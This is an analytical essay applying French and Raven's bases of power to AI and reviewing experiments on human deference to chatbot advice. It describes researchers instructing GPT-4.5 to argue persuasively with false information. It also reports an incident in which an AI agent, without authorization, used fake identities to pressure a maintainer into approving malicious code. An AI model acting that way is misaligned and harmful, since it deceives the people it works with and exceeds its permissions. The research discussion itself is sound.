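The results from the group with unchecked facts would settle the question. A participant in that group might say that the evidence convinced her, but if she stops accepting it when she hears about the AI's record, she must have been relying on the AI. The half of each group that hears nothing about the record would show how much beliefs revert for other reasons, such as forgetting.

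The result could also fall between the two predictions. Suppose that in the group with unchecked facts, belief in the myth ends up 30 points lower among people who never hear about the AI's record, but only 12 lower among those who do. By French and Raven's measure of dependence, 18 of the 30 points depended on the AI's credibility, and the other 12 could come from the information itself.

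## Which bases of power an advanced AI could hold

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments could not reward or threaten people. An AI working in a company could hold kinds of power that those chatbots lacked, but only if people first give it the means, such as a budget, the passwords to the company's accounts, or the backing of managers who tell staff to follow its schedule.

Expert and informational power are easier for an AI to acquire. When a patient asks why she should finish her tablets, a chatbot can explain without having any office, wealth or force. French and Raven expected both kinds of power to work without surveillance, so her compliance shouldn't depend on the chatbot checking whether she took them.

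An advanced AI can also advise far more people than any doctor. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 research finding that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week. Most of their messages are requests for information or practical guidance, and 30% concern paid work.

That is a strong argument that an AI will acquire these two kinds of power first. It doesn't show that they are the strongest kinds, since advice is easier to ignore than dismissal from a job. The number of users measures how many people ask a chatbot for advice, not how many take it.

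| Base | What an AI would need | Who could take it away | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | A reputation for knowing better | Users who find out about its errors | Experiments |
| Informational | Reasons that users accept | Nobody, though a better argument could reverse the effect | Experiments |
| Referent | Users who identify with it | Those users, or a supplier who changes its personality | Indirect |
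| Legitimate | A right to ask, usually granted by an institution | Whoever granted it | Indirect |
| Reward | Control of money, access or something else people want | Whoever controls the budget or the accounts | Mostly argument |
| Coercive | Control of something people fear losing, and a way to watch them | Whoever controls the accounts or the monitoring | Mostly argument |

### Advice from an AI that keeps being wrong

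Jones and colleagues tested how much influence an AI keeps when it has a poor track record. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each.

The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

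In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. 95% adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question if it had been right four times, and 61% did even if it had been wrong four times. In the second experiment, 128 students never learned the correct answers, and the advisor's record made no difference, with 90% adopting its answer after four right ones and 89% after four wrong ones.

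These rates are high partly because the student had been unsure about the fifth question. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was harder for the AI. The fifth question was now one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the advisor, while others saw only a one-line message from an "LLM Assistant" stating that answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

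| | Advisor had been right four times | Advisor had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, student learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, student did not learn them | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, student learned the answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, student did not learn them | 19% | 16% |

(The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.)

The one-line message is close to pure expert power because it gives no reasons. It persuaded far fewer students than a conversation did, so the reasons clearly mattered. But among students who learned the answers, an advisor with a good record was about three times as persuasive as one with a bad record, though both had the same instructions. The record shouldn't have mattered if the students had judged the arguments only on their content, so much of what looks like informational power in a conversation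 with an AI may be expert power.

Other explanations are possible. Students who distrusted the advisor may have thought harder about its arguments, or stopped reading them. The model could also refer to earlier conversations, so an advisor that had been right could have reminded the student that it was. The students were deciding whether to accept new advice, so the result can't show whether they would have abandoned advice they had already accepted.

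Students who didn't learn the answers still resisted some of the advisor's bad arguments. On the first four questions, when the advisor disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and only 48% of its false ones. But they didn't trust the advisor any less on the fifth question.

### Answers that people could have worked out

Most of those students had no way to look up the physics. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles that people can solve themselves but often get wrong because a tempting answer comes to mind. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

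In their first study, 359 people each answered seven such puzzles. About two-thirds could consult a version of ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly set it up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. These participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

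People without the AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to it solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They were more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as one would expect of expert power.

The 80% figure doesn't apply to everyone, because people who had already solved a puzzle had less reason to consult the AI. But the drop from 46% to 32% includes those who never consulted it, so on average the wrong advice made people worse at the puzzles.

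An AI can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked about small details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and deliberately used an AI model that nearly always answered these questions incorrectly.

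In the first experiment, people without the AI answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Participants couldn't have known that this AI was so bad at film trivia. Their experience of other chatbots may have given them good reason to trust it, and some leading models answered most of the questions correctly. The result therefore shows how much people can trust an AI because of a reputation for expertise it doesn't deserve, and isn't evidence that the participants were foolish.

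People defer less when they can accept only part of the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio and then received an AI's recommendation. Although 81% revised their portfolios, mostly in the recommended direction, they still gave considerable weight to their first choice. A saver can move halfway toward a recommendation, but someone answering a two-choice question has to accept or reject the advice, so quizzes may make people look more deferential than they are.

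### Companionship

Referent power requires people to identify with the AI. Presumably few people want to be like a chatbot, but Kelman's idea of identification also covers relationships in which the two sides have different roles. A lonely man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening might adopt its opinions because agreeing with it is part of the friendship. Kelman would expect him to keep those opinions as long as the friendship mattered to him.

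The idea that an AI could hold referent power is mostly conjecture. Jones and colleagues suggest that emotional attachment could make people easier to influence, but conversations in their first experiment lasted just over a minute on average, which is too short for attachment to develop. They did find that people rated AI advisors as more likeable than human ones, and that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. But Raven would probably have called flattery a personal reward, and advisors may have flattered people who were already changing their minds.

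A better test would be to follow regular users of a companion chatbot when the supplier changes its personality. If they lost interest in the new version and also gradually gave up opinions they had picked up from the old one, their relationship with the old version had probably been sustaining those opinions.

### Delegated authority

If a hospital tells its nurses to follow an AI's dosing schedule, the AI has legitimate power over any nurse who thinks the hospital has the right to give that instruction.

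The last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments may have involved a little legitimate power. The AI's answers appeared on the screen whether or not people wanted them, as they do in many search engines and office programs. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, about the same drop as when people had to ask for advice. Some participants may have assumed that the researchers wouldn't display an answer unless they wanted people to use it. In that case, some of the AI's influence came from the researchers' legitimate power, but the results would look the same as if it had all come from expert power.

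An AI could also have legitimate power that no institution has granted. Raven's later list includes the obligation people feel to help someone who can't manage alone, which an AI stuck on a login page could draw on by asking its user for help. The list also includes the obligation to return a favor, which a user might feel toward an assistant that has saved her hours of work. Both possibilities follow from the theory, but they depend on whether people feel they can owe anything to a machine.

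### Control of money, access and accounts

An AI that approves expenses, assigns shifts or decides who can log in controls things people need. It has reward and coercive power if it can decide how to use that control and the people affected know that it can.

An advanced AI could also make someone else's threats more effective. In French and Raven's formula, the strength of a threat depends on how much refusing raises the target's chance of punishment. Suppose a hospital fines nurses who leave gaps in their patients' records. The manager checks so few records that a careless nurse thinks she has a 20% chance of a fine, while a careful one thinks she has a 2% chance of being fined by mistake. Being careless therefore raises the perceived chance of a fine by only 18 percentage points.

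If an AI reads every record, the careless nurse's chance of being fined might rise to 95%. That is 93 points higher than the careful nurse's chance, so the same fine has about five times as much force as before. Accuracy also matters, because if the AI led the hospital to fine 30% of the careful nurses, the difference would be only 65 points.

In this example, the AI does the surveillance, but the hospital holds the coercive power because it sets the fine and can switch the AI off.

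It is harder to predict how much resistance an AI with this kind of control would provoke. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, people resented a minimum gift when the other player imposed it but not when the experimenters did. Nurses might likewise mind an automatic check less than a suspicious manager, or they might see it as a sign that the hospital distrusts them all.

These arguments come from the theory. The AIs in the advice experiments controlled no money, and in some of the experiments the researchers' reward power weakened the AI's expert power. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In their third experiment, these participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, slightly fewer than the 5.4 among participants with nothing at stake.

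### Losing expert power through mistakes

An AI's expert power should cover only the subjects it seems to know about, and should shrink when people catch it making mistakes.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) notes that earlier research on how people respond to algorithms has produced mixed results. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues reported "algorithm aversion," in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake discounted its advice even when it did better than humans. In 2019, Logg and colleagues reported "algorithm appreciation," a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's. Both findings predate today's chatbots, which can defend their advice in conversation.

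*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's reliance on generative AI falls when they see it make mistakes. In the study, 577 American adults saw an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing that a successful diagram would earn them 50 cents.

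| Failures seen | Rough value of one attempt | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The middle column is the 50-cent prize multiplied by the tool's success rate in the demonstration. Bids fell as failures rose, which supports the objection, but they fell by only 6 cents while the value in that column fell by 20. Participants were cautious about the tool when it was good and reacted weakly when it was bad. Some may have worried more about their own ability to write instructions for it, which they couldn't judge from the demonstration.

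A fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared AI advisors with human ones. The 263 participants took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and learned the correct answers as they went. On the fifth question, participants agreed with the AI 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions, and 55% of the time if it had been right on half of them. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%.

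A patchy record therefore cost the AI 35 points, which looks rather like algorithm aversion. But the AI that had been wrong half the time was still about as persuasive as a person who had always been right. (The human advisors were at a disadvantage, since many of them knew little about the questions.)

Expert power is usually limited to the subjects a person is thought to know. This limit may matter less for a general chatbot than for a doctor, because people expect a chatbot to answer questions about both medicine and mortgages. An AI's expert power could therefore be unusually broad, but also more fragile if a bad answer about a mortgage led people to doubt everything else the chatbot told them. An experiment could test this by showing people a chatbot's errors on one subject and measuring how much they trust it on another.

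The objection is strongest where people soon find out that advice was bad. An AI that gives someone a wrong train time loses some credibility the same day. As Jones and colleagues point out, the results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on many other things, and some historical and political questions never get a settled answer. On those subjects, an AI could be wrong for a long time before it lost any power.

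### The AI or its supplier

One could argue that a chatbot is only a more elaborate version of a drug company's leaflet, which can persuade a patient to take her tablets but has no power over her. Any power the chatbot seems to have would then belong to the company that built it or the business that deployed it.

The experiments give this objection considerable support. Jones and colleagues decided which answers their AI would argue for, and participants had trouble recognizing that it was following instructions. Students whose advisor had always been wrong rated the chance that it had simply made mistakes at 5.7 out of 7, and the chance that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9. A supplier could therefore build trust in an AI by making it helpful, then use that trust for the supplier's own purposes, and users might well attribute the bad advice to mistakes.

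Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about politics and fundraising, warning that whoever has access to the most capable AI could prevail over rivals who have a stronger case. The campaign would hold this power rather than the AI.

French and Raven's definitions suggest that an AI can hold power of its own, separate from that of the company behind it. Expert power depends on whom the target believes, and a user may trust a chatbot without ever having thought about the company. Similarly, a hospital has power over a patient partly because she trusts her doctor, but the doctor also has his own power, which consists of what he could get her to do without the hospital's direction.

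The same test can apply to an AI. If its supplier chooses everything it does, the power is the supplier's. An AI would have power of its own to the extent that it could influence people in ways its supplier and operator neither chose nor prevented. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in a cybersecurity test had, without authorization, used fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. An AI can therefore attempt influence that nobody asked for, but this failed attempt does not show that the agent had power over the maintainer.

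With most chatbots today, the power probably belongs more to the supplier than to the chatbot. The supplier can rewrite a chatbot's instructions overnight, and millions of users would then get different advice from a chatbot they already trusted.

### Agreement without the ability to check

Suppose a patient follows a chatbot's advice for months, in private, because she believes it. Her belief meets the definition of private acceptance. But if she can't tell good advice from bad, her agreement is willing but uninformed, and she would have agreed just as willingly to something false.

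Relying on AI might also make people worse at checking it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who used AI during endoscopy, an examination of the inside of the body with a small camera. The study reported that repeatedly deferring to the AI's recommendations can make doctors perform worse when they work without it.

If something similar happened to ordinary users, a patient would have to take on trust an explanation that she could once have judged for herself. The AI's informational power over her would turn into expert power, even though it was still giving her the same reasons. The quiz experiments show that people often fail to check an AI's answers, but they took place in single sessions, so they can't show whether people lose the ability to check.

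One reply is that people have always depended on experts they can't check. The tuberculosis patient couldn't count the bacteria when her doctor explained them, either. Relying on an expert makes sense if the expert is usually right, and when the AI's answers were correct, Shaw and Nave's participants did much better with it than without it.

People can also become more careful. In another of Shaw and Nave's studies, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% among participants without payment or feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

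This reply has limits, because even those participants followed the AI's wrong answers more than half the time. Payment and feedback also came together, so the study can't show which of them helped. Feedback probably accounted for much of the effect, since feedback alone made Jones and colleagues' students wary of an advisor that was repeatedly wrong. But researchers gave those students the right answers. A patient who wants to check what one chatbot told her may have only another chatbot to ask, and if she can't judge its answer either, she is still relying on expert power.
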